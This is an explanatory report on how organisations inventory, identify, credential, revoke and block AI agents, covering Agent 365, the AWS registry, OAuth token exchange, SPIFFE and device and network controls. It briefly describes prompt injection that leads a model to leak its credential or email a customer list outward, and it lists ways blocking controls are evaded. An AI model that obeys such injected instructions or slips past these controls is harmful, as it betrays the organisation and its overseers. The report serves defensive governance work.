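When Microsoft introduced Agent 365 in November 2025, it told customers they could track "every agent being used, built, or brought into the organization". How much an administrator can do about a tracked agent depends mainly on where it runs.

Administrators have the most options for agents built with Microsoft's own tools. They can install an agent for chosen employees, uninstall it, block it for the whole organisation, or reject a builder's request to publish it. Microsoft also explains how to delete Agent Builder agents from the console. Deletion permanently removes the agent, its files and its inventory entry. Some users may still see the agent's name for up to 24 hours, but they can't use it. Anyone investigating what the agent had been would then need another record, such as the snapshots that Defender keeps.

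Administrators have fewer options for managing synchronised agents. On 1 May 2026 Microsoft said that customers would "soon" be able to start, stop and delete agents in Amazon's and Google's clouds. Under Microsoft's later setup instructions, an administrator must give Agent 365 permission to list agents, read their details and delete them in both clouds, and also to run them in Amazon's. Neither set of permissions includes starting or stopping an agent.

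The lack of a stop command matters when an administrator suspects an agent but isn't sure. Stopping it would let her investigate and restart it if it turned out to be harmless. If she deletes it, a colleague may have to rebuild it, and she may lose evidence she needs.

In November 2026 Microsoft announced a different control that gives agents from connected platforms an identity in Entra. An administrator can then set conditions on an agent's access or revoke that access. Microsoft was introducing this for agents on 11 outside platforms, including Amazon's and Google's, and expected to finish in December. Revoking access stops an agent from using services that rely on its Entra identity, but it does not shut down an agent running in Amazon's cloud, and that agent may still be able to use a separate credential to reach an Amazon database.

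These features have also been released more slowly than planned. In April, Microsoft's product roadmap scheduled general availability of registry synchronisation for July 2026. In its November announcement, Microsoft still labelled the expanded connections a preview and said their capabilities varied by platform.

According to these instructions, an administrator could use Microsoft's console to delete an agent in Amazon's cloud but not one that a colleague built in Microsoft Foundry, even though the console lists both. This is because the deletion procedure for Microsoft's own agents covers only those built in Agent Builder. The colleague may be able to delete the agent in Foundry itself.

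Controlling agents from a central list also creates a new risk. The access key for Amazon grants permission to run and delete the agents it covers, so anyone who stole the key could do the same. A company that wanted only an up-to-date list might prefer a read-only key, if Agent 365 accepted one.

Administrators have the least control over agents that Microsoft's software has merely discovered. In August 2026 the Shadow AI page covered seven agents, including ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop and OpenClaw. According to Microsoft, administrators could block only OpenClaw, and only on Windows devices enrolled in Intune, the company's device-management service.

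A separate part of the registry covers local coding agents. Nair (2026), in *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre*, lists 23 of them. Microsoft's software could detect all 23 but block only seven: Google's Gemini CLI and six extensions for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor were among those it could not block. An administrator could block the Claude Code extension, but a developer could still run Claude Code as a separate program.

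Administrators may also struggle to match a discovered agent with the software they can restrict. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) explains that Intune's application inventory contains installed Windows programs, and one agent may correspond to several of them. An agent that runs as an editor extension may have no entry of its own in that inventory, even though it appears in the list of agents.

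| Agent | How its record arises | What the administrator can do from Microsoft's console |
|---|---|---|
| Built with Microsoft's tools | Automatically, when somebody builds it | Block it, at least in Copilot Chat; reassign it if it comes from Agent Builder or Copilot Studio; delete it if it comes from Agent Builder |
| Synchronised from Amazon or Google | An administrator connects the account and copies the list | Delete it; revoke its Entra access where that feature has arrived |
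| Discovered on a laptop | Security software recognises it | Block it if it is one of the few supported products and the device is managed |

### Amazon's registry

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers an Agent Registry, which serves as a catalog where developers can find agents and tools to reuse and as a list for administrators. AiSeek's *AWS Agent Registry launches in GovCloud US‑West* (2026), an article from a news-summary site, reports that AWS made it available in one of its regions for American government customers in November. The service includes an approval process and a log for auditors.

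A developer can create a record by entering the details or by giving the registry a web address to fetch them from. AWS's *Registry sync records* gives the example of an MCP server, and the same method works for agent cards, which are files that describe an agent's abilities to other agents. Fetching the details saves the developer from copying them by hand and makes the record easier to update. However, the details come from whoever runs the agent or server, so the registry will copy any errors or omissions.

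Approval does not solve this problem. Atlan's *What is AWS Agent Registry* says approval shows "someone looked at a resource, not that it's still correct". Atlan sells a product that it says closes this gap, but the criticism is right. An administrator might approve the ticket-summarising agent in March and have no reason to look at it again when it starts issuing refunds in June.

The AWS registry's approval process applies to catalog entries, whereas Agent 365 also lets administrators act on some of the agents themselves. An agent can run in an AWS account without an entry, and AWS evidently expects this, because it has also built a service to look for such agents. AiSeek's *AWS Opens a Gated Preview of Continuum for Agents Across Four Regions* (2026) reports that AWS announced the service, Continuum for agents, on 1 December. The service searches AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure,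 and reports each agent's configuration and permissions without requiring anyone to register the agent or change its code.

Microsoft can list agents that run on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon is starting to list agents that run on Microsoft's. A company that used both services might have two records of the same agent, with different names and dates. Adding the totals would count that agent twice. To match the records, the company would need some detail common to both, such as the agent's identifier on its original platform.

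### How complete the lists are

An inventory's completeness is the share of an organisation's agents that it contains. Microsoft's figure of 50 million registered agents does not measure completeness, because nobody knows how many unregistered agents its customers have. The figure may also include agents that are no longer in use.

The Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security survey cited earlier asked 418 people about their own organisations. While 68% claimed high visibility into their agents, 82% said they had found agents they had not known about. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least half gave both answers, because 68 and 82 add up to 150.

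Many respondents may have overestimated their visibility, but an organisation with a good discovery program will also find unknown agents, and one that never looks may find none. The 82% figure therefore does not show whether the organisations' lists are now nearly complete or still missing most agents. It also counts a company that found one forgotten test agent the same as one that found 500 agents with access to customer data.

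65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent, so by the same arithmetic, at least 33% both claimed high visibility and reported an incident. If the agents in those incidents were already in the inventory but had too many permissions, a more complete inventory would not have helped.

The sample size is a smaller problem. If the 418 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 68% figure would be about 4.5 percentage points. That margin does not account for self-selection. People who have recently had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about agent security.

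Token Security sells security products for agents and other software that has its own credentials, so it benefits if potential customers worry about agents they can't see. The answers may still be true. A vendor-commissioned survey can show that many respondents are familiar with a problem, and repeating the same questions every year could show whether their experience was changing. But such a survey can't show how many agents a typical inventory misses, or whether buying the sponsor's product would reduce that number.

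An organisation could better estimate how many agents it has by comparing two methods of discovery. Suppose a scan of its laptops finds 200 agents, its network logs show 150, and 100 agents appear in both. The logs include half of the agents that the scan found. If they also include half of all the agents, the total is 300. The two methods together found 250, so about 50 remain undiscovered.

This calculation assumes that an agent is equally likely to appear in the logs whether or not the scan found it. That is doubtful for home-made agents, which both a scan for known products and a search for known services may miss. If they do, the true total is higher than 300. Robbes and colleagues' estimate for GitHub projects relied on a similar assumption. The comparison would still give a company an estimate from its own records, which it could check by searching a few laptops thoroughly.

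### Public registers

Governments have set up public lists of AI systems to inform citizens about how officials and companies use AI. These lists are not meant to track each piece of running software.

In the United States, a December 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their AI use cases every year and publish the list, apart from sensitive entries. Use cases are the tasks for which an agency uses AI, such as sorting applications or predicting when equipment will need repair. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Of the 23 agencies it reviewed, 20 had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses.

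Only five of those 20 agencies had supplied comprehensive information about every use they listed. The other 15 had gaps or errors in their data. Some had left out required details, such as whether a system was in development or in operation, and two had included systems that they later decided were not AI. Auditors can find blank fields by reading the inventory, but to find a use that an agency never reported, they would need outside evidence, such as contracts or the discovery methods that companies use on their own networks.

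The federal inventories do not record individual agents. An agency that uses an agent to sort applications could describe the task in one entry whether it ran one copy or a thousand, and could switch to another company's agent without changing the description. Many entries concern systems that are not agents, such as software that classifies images.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. These are mostly systems for uses the Act lists, including recruitment, education and credit decisions. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must register it before putting it on the market. The entry includes the provider's name, the system's name and intended purpose, a short description of how it works, and whether it is still on the market. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties, but in November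 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most of these areas until December 2027 at the latest.

Public authorities that use a high-risk system must generally register their use as well, but most private companies do not have to. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, are listed in national registers instead.

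The EU database has one entry per product. If 500 private employers bought the same recruitment agent, the provider would make one entry, which would not include the employers' names or the number of copies they ran. The entry would stay the same if an employer switched off its copy, because the status field records whether the product is on the market. An agent that an employee assembled at home to update customer records would probably not appear in the database, because the Act does not list updating customer records as a high-risk use.

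## Identity and credentials for agents

Listing the analyst's agent in a registry is not enough for the customer database to recognise it, because any program can send a request under the agent's name. The agent must also present a credential, which is a secret or signed token that gives a program access to a service. Authentication is the check on who is making a request, and authorisation is the decision about what that party may do.

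Because a service makes these checks itself, it can refuse even an agent on a private computer, such as the analyst's home agent. But many agents have no credentials of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent parties with their own identities. The others let agents use people's credentials or shared API keys, with shared keys accounting for 45.6%. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends to a service to gain access. If five agents share a key, the service cannot tell which of them sent a request, and revoking the key to stop one agent also cuts off the other four.

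### How a running program gets an identity

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to give agents identities using existing methods for other server software. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and requires it to have exactly one identifier. The identifier is unique within a trust domain, a group of systems that rely on the same authority for identities. An employer and its cloud supplier might each run their own trust domain.

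An identifier alone does not prove which program is using it, because any program can copy it. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a set of specifications for linking identifiers to credentials, and SPIRE is the software that most directly implements it. Otsuka and colleagues explain how SPIRE decides whether a program should get a credential.

Suppose the employer runs the analyst's agent on a company server. An administrator first registers the agent's identifier and the properties that the running program must have, such as the user account it runs under or the digest of its container image. A container image is a package containing a program and the files it needs. The digest is a short code computed from the image's contents, so a changed image has a different digest.

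When the agent starts, it asks a SPIRE component on the same server for a credential. SPIRE examines the requesting program and compares its properties with the registered ones, a check called attestation. If they match, SPIRE issues a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), a signed credential that contains the agent's identifier. Another program on the server cannot get the agent's SVID just by asking for it, because its properties do not match.

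This protection depends on which properties the administrator chose. If the administrator registered only the user account, every program running under that account would pass. That would be a serious weakness on the analyst's laptop, where her agent, her browser and any script she downloads all run under her account. Adding the digest would exclude the other programs, but the administrator would have to update the registration for each new version of the agent.

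Kasselman and colleagues recommend credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically. Each renewal can repeat the attestation, so an agent that no longer has the required properties can lose its identity without anyone having to cancel it.

They also forbid giving the language model access to the credential. The program around the model should hold the credential and attach it to requests. Otherwise an attacker could hide instructions in a web page or document (prompt injection) that lead the model to reveal the credential.

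### Proving possession of a key

A service accepts a bearer token from anyone who presents it, so a thief who copies an agent's token can use it as the agent would. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave tokens and API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A credential is harder to misuse if the agent must also prove that it holds a matching private key. The agent signs each request with this key, which it never shares, and the service checks the signature using the public key in the credential. A thief who has only the credential cannot produce a valid signature.

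The signature should cover enough of the request to make a copy useless. Kasselman and colleagues describe a proof token that the agent creates and signs for a particular request. The token includes the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a code computed from the credential. If a thief copies the whole request and resends it, a service that tracks the numbers can reject the duplicate, and a different service can reject it because the token names another recipient.

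An agent can instead prove possession of its private key when it opens a connection, using mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. This works well when the agent connects directly to the service. If a company proxy ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, the service can identify only the proxy. A signature on the request itself can pass through the proxy, and websites can also use such signatures to recognise requests from agents.

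SPIFFE doesn't guarantee this protection, because one of its credential formats, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer token. A key also doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the running agent, because the attacker can make it sign new requests. Storing the key in a security chip makes it harder to copy to another machine, but the attacker could still use it on the original one.

### A token for the user and the agent

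The SVID identifies the program but not the person it is working for. To identify that person, the agent can use OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the access grants that administrators see in Google Workspace. The analyst logs in through her browser, without giving the agent her password, and approves the access it has requested. An authorisation server for the customer database then issues the agent an access token. In Kasselman and colleagues' design, the token lists the agent as the client and the analyst as the subject, the person the agent acts for.

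If an agent shares its access token when it passes part of a job to another agent, the second agent can act as the first, and a thief has another place to steal the token. A method called token exchange lets the second agent get its own token instead.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines two kinds of exchange and permits both. In delegation, the new token identifies both the user and the agent acting for her. In impersonation, it identifies only the user, so a service that receives it cannot tell whether the agent or the user is making the request.

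To request delegation, the second agent sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token represents the analyst, and the actor token represents the agent that will use the new token. The server checks both and decides whether to issue a combined token. The analyst's token can list who may act for her, and the server can check this list before issuing the combined token.

### A chain of three agents

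Suppose the analyst asks a coordinating agent to correct out-of-date customer addresses. The coordinating agent asks a matching agent to find them, and the matching agent asks a lookup agent to read postcodes from the customer database. The analyst's employer runs all three agents and one authorisation server.

When the coordinating agent calls the matching agent, it presents the token that the analyst approved. The matching agent sends that token and its own credential to the authorisation server and receives a new token for calling the lookup agent. The lookup agent repeats the exchange to get a token for the database.

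| Token | User | Agent presenting it | Earlier agents | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent to matching agent | Analyst | Coordinating agent | None | Read and edit addresses |
| Matching agent to lookup agent | Analyst | Matching agent | Coordinating agent | Read addresses |
| Lookup agent to database | Analyst | Lookup agent | Matching agent, coordinating agent | Read postcodes |

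Each recipient can check that the authorisation server signed the token, that the token has not expired and that it was meant for that recipient. The recipient can also read the identities of the agent presenting the token and the user. If the token includes a public key, the recipient can check that the agent holds the matching private key.

Jones describes the earlier agents' names, however, as "informational only" and says services must not use them to decide whether to grant access. If the employer had banned the coordinating agent from customer data, the database could not use that ban as a reason to refuse the lookup agent's request. The authorisation server would have to enforce the ban by refusing one of the exchanges.

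The database also has no independent evidence that the coordinating agent started the task. It can verify only that the authorisation server put that agent in the history. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the 2020 standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the history across exchanges. Two authorisation servers could both follow the standard even if one kept the list of earlier agents and the other dropped it.

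### Where the link to the human breaks

Any token exchange can break the link between the user and her agents. If the matching agent sends the analyst's token without an actor token, delegation is impossible, so the new token can only impersonate her. The database will then record the agents' work as her own. If the lookup agent instead requests a token on its own behalf, as an agent that runs scheduled jobs normally would, the new token will identify the lookup agent but not the analyst.

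The link between an agent's actions and the person who started them is especially hard to preserve across companies. Suppose an analyst's request goes to a lookup agent owned by an outside supplier with its own authorisation server. To preserve the link, the supplier's server must trust tokens from the employer's server and copy the analyst's identity into the tokens it issues. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service in such a chain trace the request back to the person who started it.

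A complete history would also reveal more than the supplier needs to know, possibly including the analyst's name and the employer's internal agents. Kasselman and colleagues advise disclosing only the information required for the decision. Prasad and colleagues propose several kinds of history, including ones that disclose every agent, some of the agents, or only the agent presenting the token. Disclosing less protects the analyst's privacy, but an investigator at the supplier would then need the employer's help to find out who started the task.

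Even a token that identifies the analyst does not show that she approved a particular step. She approved the coordinating agent's access but may not know that the lookup agent exists. For sensitive actions, the authorisation server can use the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication standard to send a request to her phone and wait for her approval. NIST warns that people who receive many such requests start approving them without reading them. Their approvals are then poor evidence that they wanted the actions.

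### Why permissions should only narrow

In the example, the analyst may read, edit and delete whole customer records, while the lookup agent may only read postcodes. Let P₀ be the analyst's permissions and P₁, P₂ and P₃ those of the coordinating, matching and lookup agents. The principle of scope attenuation requires

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃

so no agent gains a permission that the party before it lacked.

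Without this rule, an employee could get around her own limits by asking an agent with wider access to do the work. The rule also limits the damage from a compromised agent. An attacker who took over the lookup agent could read postcodes under the analyst's authority but could not delete her customer records.

The authorisation server has to enforce a policy that the matching agent may only read. Otherwise, because the coordinating agent's token includes permission to edit addresses, the matching agent could ask for that permission when it exchanges the token. Alternatively, the coordinating agent could get a read-only token before calling the matching agent, so that there is no editing permission to pass on.

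A badly constructed request can accidentally give an agent more access than it needs. Under Jones's rules, a request for several permissions at several services covers each permission at each service. Suppose an agent needs to read from the customer database and write to a mailing list. If it asks for "read" and "write" at both services in a single request, the resulting token would also let it write to the database and read the mailing list. A separate request for each service would avoid this.

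Comparing permissions is harder when companies give them different names. The employer might call a permission "read addresses" while the supplier calls one "basic customer access". An authorisation server cannot determine whether the second is narrower than the first unless somebody has specified exactly what each includes. Otsuka and colleagues identify this lack of a shared vocabulary as a reason services cannot automatically check that permissions have narrowed.

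They also describe a weakness in the Model Context Protocol. Once an agent has authenticated to an MCP server, it can use every tool there without a separate check for each one. If the lookup agent reached the database through a server that also offered a deletion tool, a chain of tokens with progressively narrower permissions would not stop it from using that tool. The server's owner could add a check to each tool or move the deletion tool to a different server.

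A token may also allow more than one use of the same permission. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who finds an access token in a log file and uses it to start a new, larger payment. They recommend exchanging access tokens for transaction tokens inside a service made up of many smaller programs. A transaction token is valid only for one transaction with specific details, so it would not work for the attacker's payment.

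### Agents that introduce themselves

Before an agent hands work to another company's agent, it must identify that agent. Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, uses agent cards for this. The operator publishes a card at a standard location on its website, listing the agent's name, address, skills and authentication requirements. The operator can also sign the card. A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key published the card and that nobody has altered it since.

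The signature on an agent card does not show that the card's contents are true. A fraudster could publish a card for an "official address service" and sign it with a newly created key. Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for the contents of an agent card. A card would be more convincing if the reader already knew the operator's key, for example from a contract with the operator.

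Xu (2026) argues in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* that outsiders cannot tell an accepted agent from an imitation or an outdated copy unless somebody keeps a signed record of which versions are current. In the proposed system, registrars check evidence about a new agent, and a central service accepts or rejects its identity. Other agents can then check the record before contacting it. The central service would help detect imitations of agents that had joined, but it could not establish whether an agent that never joined was fraudulent or merely unregistered.

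A hosting platform can vouch for its own agents more easily because it runs them. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, proposes that a platform give each hosted agent a permanent identifier and sign statements about which agent is making a request. An outside service would set up trust in the platform once for each customer and could then recognise that customer's agents without registering them individually. This would not help the analyst's home agent, because no platform hosts it.

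### Revocation

Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before it expires. Once an agent has been identified, revoking its credential can help control what it does, but only if the services that receive the credential learn that it was revoked and refuse further requests.

Services can check tokens in two ways. Many access tokens are signed documents, so a service can verify the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server. This is fast, but the service can't tell whether the token has been revoked. Alternatively, the service can ask the authorisation server whether the token is still active, which is called introspection. If the service does this for every request, revocation takes effect at the next request, but the service then depends on the authorisation server to answer quickly.

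The delay can matter a great deal. Jones's examples include one token that lasts a minute and others that last an hour. Suppose an agent gets an hour-long token at 9:00 and an administrator revokes it at 9:10. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until 10:00, which gives an agent making one request a second time for 3,000 more. With one-minute tokens, the agent would lose access within a minute, provided the authorisation server refused to issue another.

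Short token lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the authorisation server. An agent working for eight hours would need eight one-hour tokens or 480 one-minute tokens. If the server failed, agents with one-minute tokens would lose access within a minute, including those doing useful work.

A chain of agents can extend the delay. Under Jones's standard, revoking a token does not generally revoke the tokens that other agents obtained in exchange for it. Suppose the coordinating agent gets its token at 9:00, the matching agent exchanges it at 9:05, and the lookup agent makes its own exchange at 9:06. Each new token lasts an hour. If the administrator revokes only the coordinating agent's token at 9:10, the lookup agent can keep reading postcodes until 10:06.

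The lookup agent might exchange its token again at 10:05 and receive another hour of access. The authorisation server can prevent this by tracking related tokens and revoking them together, or by giving every new token the same expiry time as the original. The standard allows these measures but doesn't require them.

Kasselman and colleagues describe a way to notify services sooner. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit standards organisation, has published the Shared Signals Framework and a companion specification for changes in access. For example, when an administrator disables an agent, the employer's identity system can send a signal to every subscribed service. The service should then end the agent's sessions, discard its stored tokens or reduce its permissions.

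In the draft, subscribing to signals is optional. A service that receives one must stop accepting the revoked access "without undue delay", but the draft gives no specific time limit. A supplier that never subscribed could keep accepting the agent's token until it expired, even if the employer sent the signal immediately.

The party that issued a credential also controls its revocation. If a supplier issued the lookup agent's credential, the employer can refuse it at its own database but has to ask the supplier to revoke it for other services. As with Entra, the agent itself can keep running after either step.

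### When an agent borrows its user's login

The analyst's laptop agent may use her credentials instead of its own. She might type her password into the agent, or the agent might use a browser where she is already logged in. NIST reports that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common.

If the agent started making mistakes in the customer records, an administrator could stop it by disabling the analyst's account, but then the analyst couldn't work either. Resetting her password and ending her sessions would also lock both of them out until she logged in again. The agent would then regain access if she gave it the new password or let it use the new browser session.

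If the analyst changed 40 records on Tuesday and the agent changed 260, the database's log would show 300 changes by the analyst. If 100 of them came within one minute, an investigator might suspect that a person did not make them. The investigator might also compare the log with records of the programs running on the laptop, if the company kept them. Neither check would help much if the agent worked slowly while the analyst was at her desk.

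This creates problems for non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone took an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. The analyst could blame the agent for a change she made herself, or be blamed for one she neither requested nor noticed. NIST singles out financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas where non-repudiation is especially important.

A delegated token would solve much of the problem, because the company could revoke the agent's access without affecting the analyst's login, and the database could record the agent and the analyst separately. But the database has to support delegated tokens, and the analyst has to use them. If getting a token takes a week and typing a password takes a minute, a strict rule may push her towards the password. For consumer services, NIST says the secure method must also be the easy one.

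Some companies could use a token vault as a partial remedy. Otsuka and colleagues describe a vault that keeps the real credential, such as an analyst's database password, and gives the agent a reference to it. The vault then makes the request for the agent or supplies a short-lived, single-use token. An administrator can cancel the reference without changing the analyst's password. But if the vault logs in to the database as the analyst, the database will still record the agent's changes as hers, and only the vault's log will show that an agent requested them.

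Consumer services have less control than employers over how people use agents. A bank does not manage its customers' computers and may be unable to tell an agent from a customer if both use the same password. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for private records that might come from the authorised user, an agent she has chosen, or a program imitating that agent. If all three used her login, they would look the same to the bank. The FIDO Alliance, whose standards underlie many passwordless logins, is looking at credentials that link agents to their users. NIST describes that work as in its early phases.

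### What a valid credential does not prove

A valid credential does not show that an agent is following its instructions. For example, a support agent with permission to read customer records and send email might open a ticket in which an attacker tells it to email a customer list to an outside address. If the agent does so, its identity, signature and permissions may all pass their checks. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem, because an attacker gets a trusted program to misuse its legitimate authority.

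Otsuka and colleagues argue that current methods authenticate the "container" of an agent and cannot establish what it will do next. They cite a proposal to include a code computed from the model's parameters in the agent's identity document, so that changing the model would invalidate the agent's identity. This could reveal that the model had been replaced without authorisation, but an unchanged model can still respond badly to a hostile document. The check would also be difficult for agents that use a commercial model over the internet, because SPIRE can examine the program on the employer's server but the model runs on the provider's computers.

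A credential does not prove that the agent presenting it is the only copy. The same agent software can run as thousands of programs at once, all of which may legitimately qualify for the same identity. If each copy had its own credential and key, a service could tell them apart, as long as nobody copied the keys. Storing the keys in hardware makes them harder to copy, but somebody could still copy the model and instructions to another computer and give that copy a different credential. Revoking the first credential would not affect the second agent.

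A service also cannot conclude that no agents are present just because it has seen no agent credentials. As with access grants, an agent that uses a person's login or works only with local files leaves no record of its own. An employer's identity system can count only the identities it has issued, so it misses agents that don't have one. Governments could make agent identifiers compulsory, but operators who wanted to avoid detection would still have a reason to use a human login.

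Despite these limits, credentials have a narrower but valuable use. An employer that protects the keys and gives each agent its own identity can trace requests to an agent and withdraw that agent's access. The employer doesn't have comparable control over an agent that logs in with a person's valid password.

### The state of the standards in late 2026

The basic parts of this system are older than today's agents. The IETF published token exchange as a standard in January 2020, and it has also published standards for the general OAuth 2.0 framework, token introspection and signed web requests. The OpenID Foundation has final specifications for shared security signals. Companies can use these methods now. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, runs a combination of SPIFFE, OAuth and newer workload-identity methods in production.

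The IETF's work on combining these parts for agents is less advanced. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, published the third revision of their draft in July 2026. By 9 September, the IETF working group on workload identity (WIMSE) had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means that the group will develop the document, but does not make it a standard.

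The July draft depends on several other drafts that were also unfinished. Kasselman and colleagues list drafts for workload identifiers, workload credentials, proof tokens, transaction tokens and the transfer of identity between companies. A related draft on signing requests between programs had reached the working group's last call for comments by early September, according to the IETF's WIMSE mailing list (2026). Otsuka and colleagues had criticised the first version of the agent draft because its security section contained only a placeholder. The July version has a short security section that refers readers to the guidance for each component but contains little about new risks that might arise from using the components together.

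Delegation chains are the least settled part of agent identity and credentials. In June, Prasad and colleagues proposed six formats for recording a chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that existing standards do not represent the user and agent consistently in different kinds of token. Both documents are individual drafts, which can be submitted without the IETF's endorsement. McGuinness's was due to expire on 1 November, and Prasad and colleagues' will expire on 17 December unless they renew it. Another proposal for narrowing permissions along a chain appeared on the WIMSE mailing list in September.

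The OpenID Foundation also has an AI Identity Management Community Group. In March, the group's threat-modelling subgroup submitted the Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). The submission is advice to a government agency and does not set rules for implementing agent identity. The Foundation's finished specifications cover logins, approvals and security signals for many kinds of software, so companies still have to work out how to apply them to chains of agents.

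NIST is at an earlier stage than the IETF. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a session about that feedback. In that description, the demonstration project was still "planned".

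NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and now uses "SI", short for super intelligence, in place of AI. NIST has published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but it has not yet produced a draft project description. An organisation that wants to give its agents separate identities can start with the published OAuth standards and SPIFFE, but must choose its own rules for chains that cross into another company.

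## Blocking agents on an organisation's devices and networks

Revoking an agent's credentials cuts off its access to services but leaves it running. To stop the agent itself, or block an action before it takes effect, the analyst's employer needs an enforcement point closer to the agent. The employer can set rules on the devices it manages, filter the traffic that leaves them, or put a gateway between agents and their tools.

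### Rules about which programs may run

An operating system can check a program against a blocklist or an allowlist before starting it. A blocklist stops the programs on it and lets everything else run, while an allowlist permits only the programs on it. A blocklist misses any agent not on it, including one an analyst wrote herself. An allowlist would stop her agent if it ran as its own program. But if the agent is a Python script and the company permits Python for other work, the script may run too, unless the allowlist also restricts scripts.

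Commercial agents cause a similar difficulty. Canale and Soulis point out that many run inside legitimate, signed programs, such as the part of a code editor that hosts extensions. Blocking the host program would stop the editor as well as the agent.

Either kind of rule works only on a device that accepts the company's instructions, which in Microsoft's case means a Windows computer enrolled in Intune. The user must also be unable to remove the rule. Canale and Soulis concede that a determined user with administrator rights can defeat their detector, and a blocking rule has the same weakness.

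Microsoft relied on such a rule when it promised in May 2026 to block "common ways" that OpenClaw runs. According to Microsoft's documentation from that month, an administrator blocks OpenClaw by creating an Intune policy that spreads to every enrolled Windows device. The policy can take from 15 minutes to eight hours to apply. An agent altering customer records overnight might finish before the block took effect.

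A rule that recognised OpenClaw by its usual folder, for example, would miss a copy in another folder. Administrators can add restrictions to the policy, but they would have to know which other routes to block.

In the same announcement, Microsoft said it would soon extend discovery and management of local agents to GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Six months later, administrators still could not block either program, and Nair's list included no way to block Microsoft's own Scout agent.

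By November, Microsoft offered several device controls that covered different software:

| Control | Effect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Block for shadow agents | Stops common ways of running the agent | OpenClaw, as of August |
| Block for local coding agents | Blocks the listed program or extension | Gemini CLI and six editor extensions |
| Software compliance policy (preview) | Cuts the whole device off from protected company data | Programs that Intune lists as installed Windows or Microsoft Store apps |
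| Containment policy | Limits an agent's access to folders and the network | Agents built to use Microsoft's containers, starting with GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex CLI |

The compliance policy restricts access to data but does not stop the agent. If Intune finds the forbidden program among the device's installed applications and the company has set the necessary access rule, protected services block the whole device, even while the agent is idle. Microsoft says the employee can regain access by uninstalling the program and requesting an immediate check.

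In the preview, administrators cannot select editor extensions, standalone executables or packages from npm, the JavaScript package registry. This excludes many coding agents. On Canale and Soulis's test workstation, for instance, Claude Code was present as an editor extension and an npm package. The control also depends on an inventory that is off by default. According to KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents*, devices report nothing to it until an administrator assigns them a data-collection policy.

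Locking out a device because of one program is a severe response. An employee who installed a chat application out of curiosity could lose access to her email, files and meetings at once. KBY Technologies recommends testing the policy on a small group and, where possible, running the access rule in a report-only mode before enforcing it, to see who would be locked out.

The containment policy is less drastic because it lets the agent keep working within limits. A developer builds the agent to run each task in a Microsoft Execution Container, an environment whose restrictions Windows enforces. Windows denies any request for a container whose permissions would exceed the maximum that the administrator has set. The administrator might let a coding agent change files in one project but keep it out of a folder of passwords.

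This gives an employer some control over Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI, which it cannot block using the list of local agents. But the agent's developer has to adopt the containers. A home-made script that does not request one runs with the analyst's ordinary permissions.

Of the analyst's three agents, device rules work best on the laptop agent, provided the rules cover that product. They do not apply to the home agent, because her own computer is not enrolled. The platform agent does not run on her laptop, so her employer has to restrict it through the platform.

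### Filtering network traffic

A network filter allows or blocks a connection, usually based on its destination. If the laptop agent uses a commercial model, blocking the model provider's address prevents the agent from choosing its next action, though the program may keep running.

A filter can only block traffic that passes through it, so an office firewall does not protect a laptop in a hotel unless software on the laptop sends its traffic through the company's filter. Microsoft's Global Secure Access does this. Since May, Microsoft has offered network controls that can restrict agents on employees' devices, including OpenClaw, to approved web destinations. Administrators can also use the product's findings to block or monitor particular AI applications.

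The filter must also recognise the destination. An agent can reach the same model through an aggregator, which resells many companies' models, or through a relay, which passes requests to a provider under an unrelated web address. Canale and Soulis's catalog has 50 entries for model providers and another 69 for aggregators, relays, gateways and companies that host open-weight models. A filter that blocked only the model providers would leave the other routes open. The catalog also omits any relays that its compilers didn't know about.

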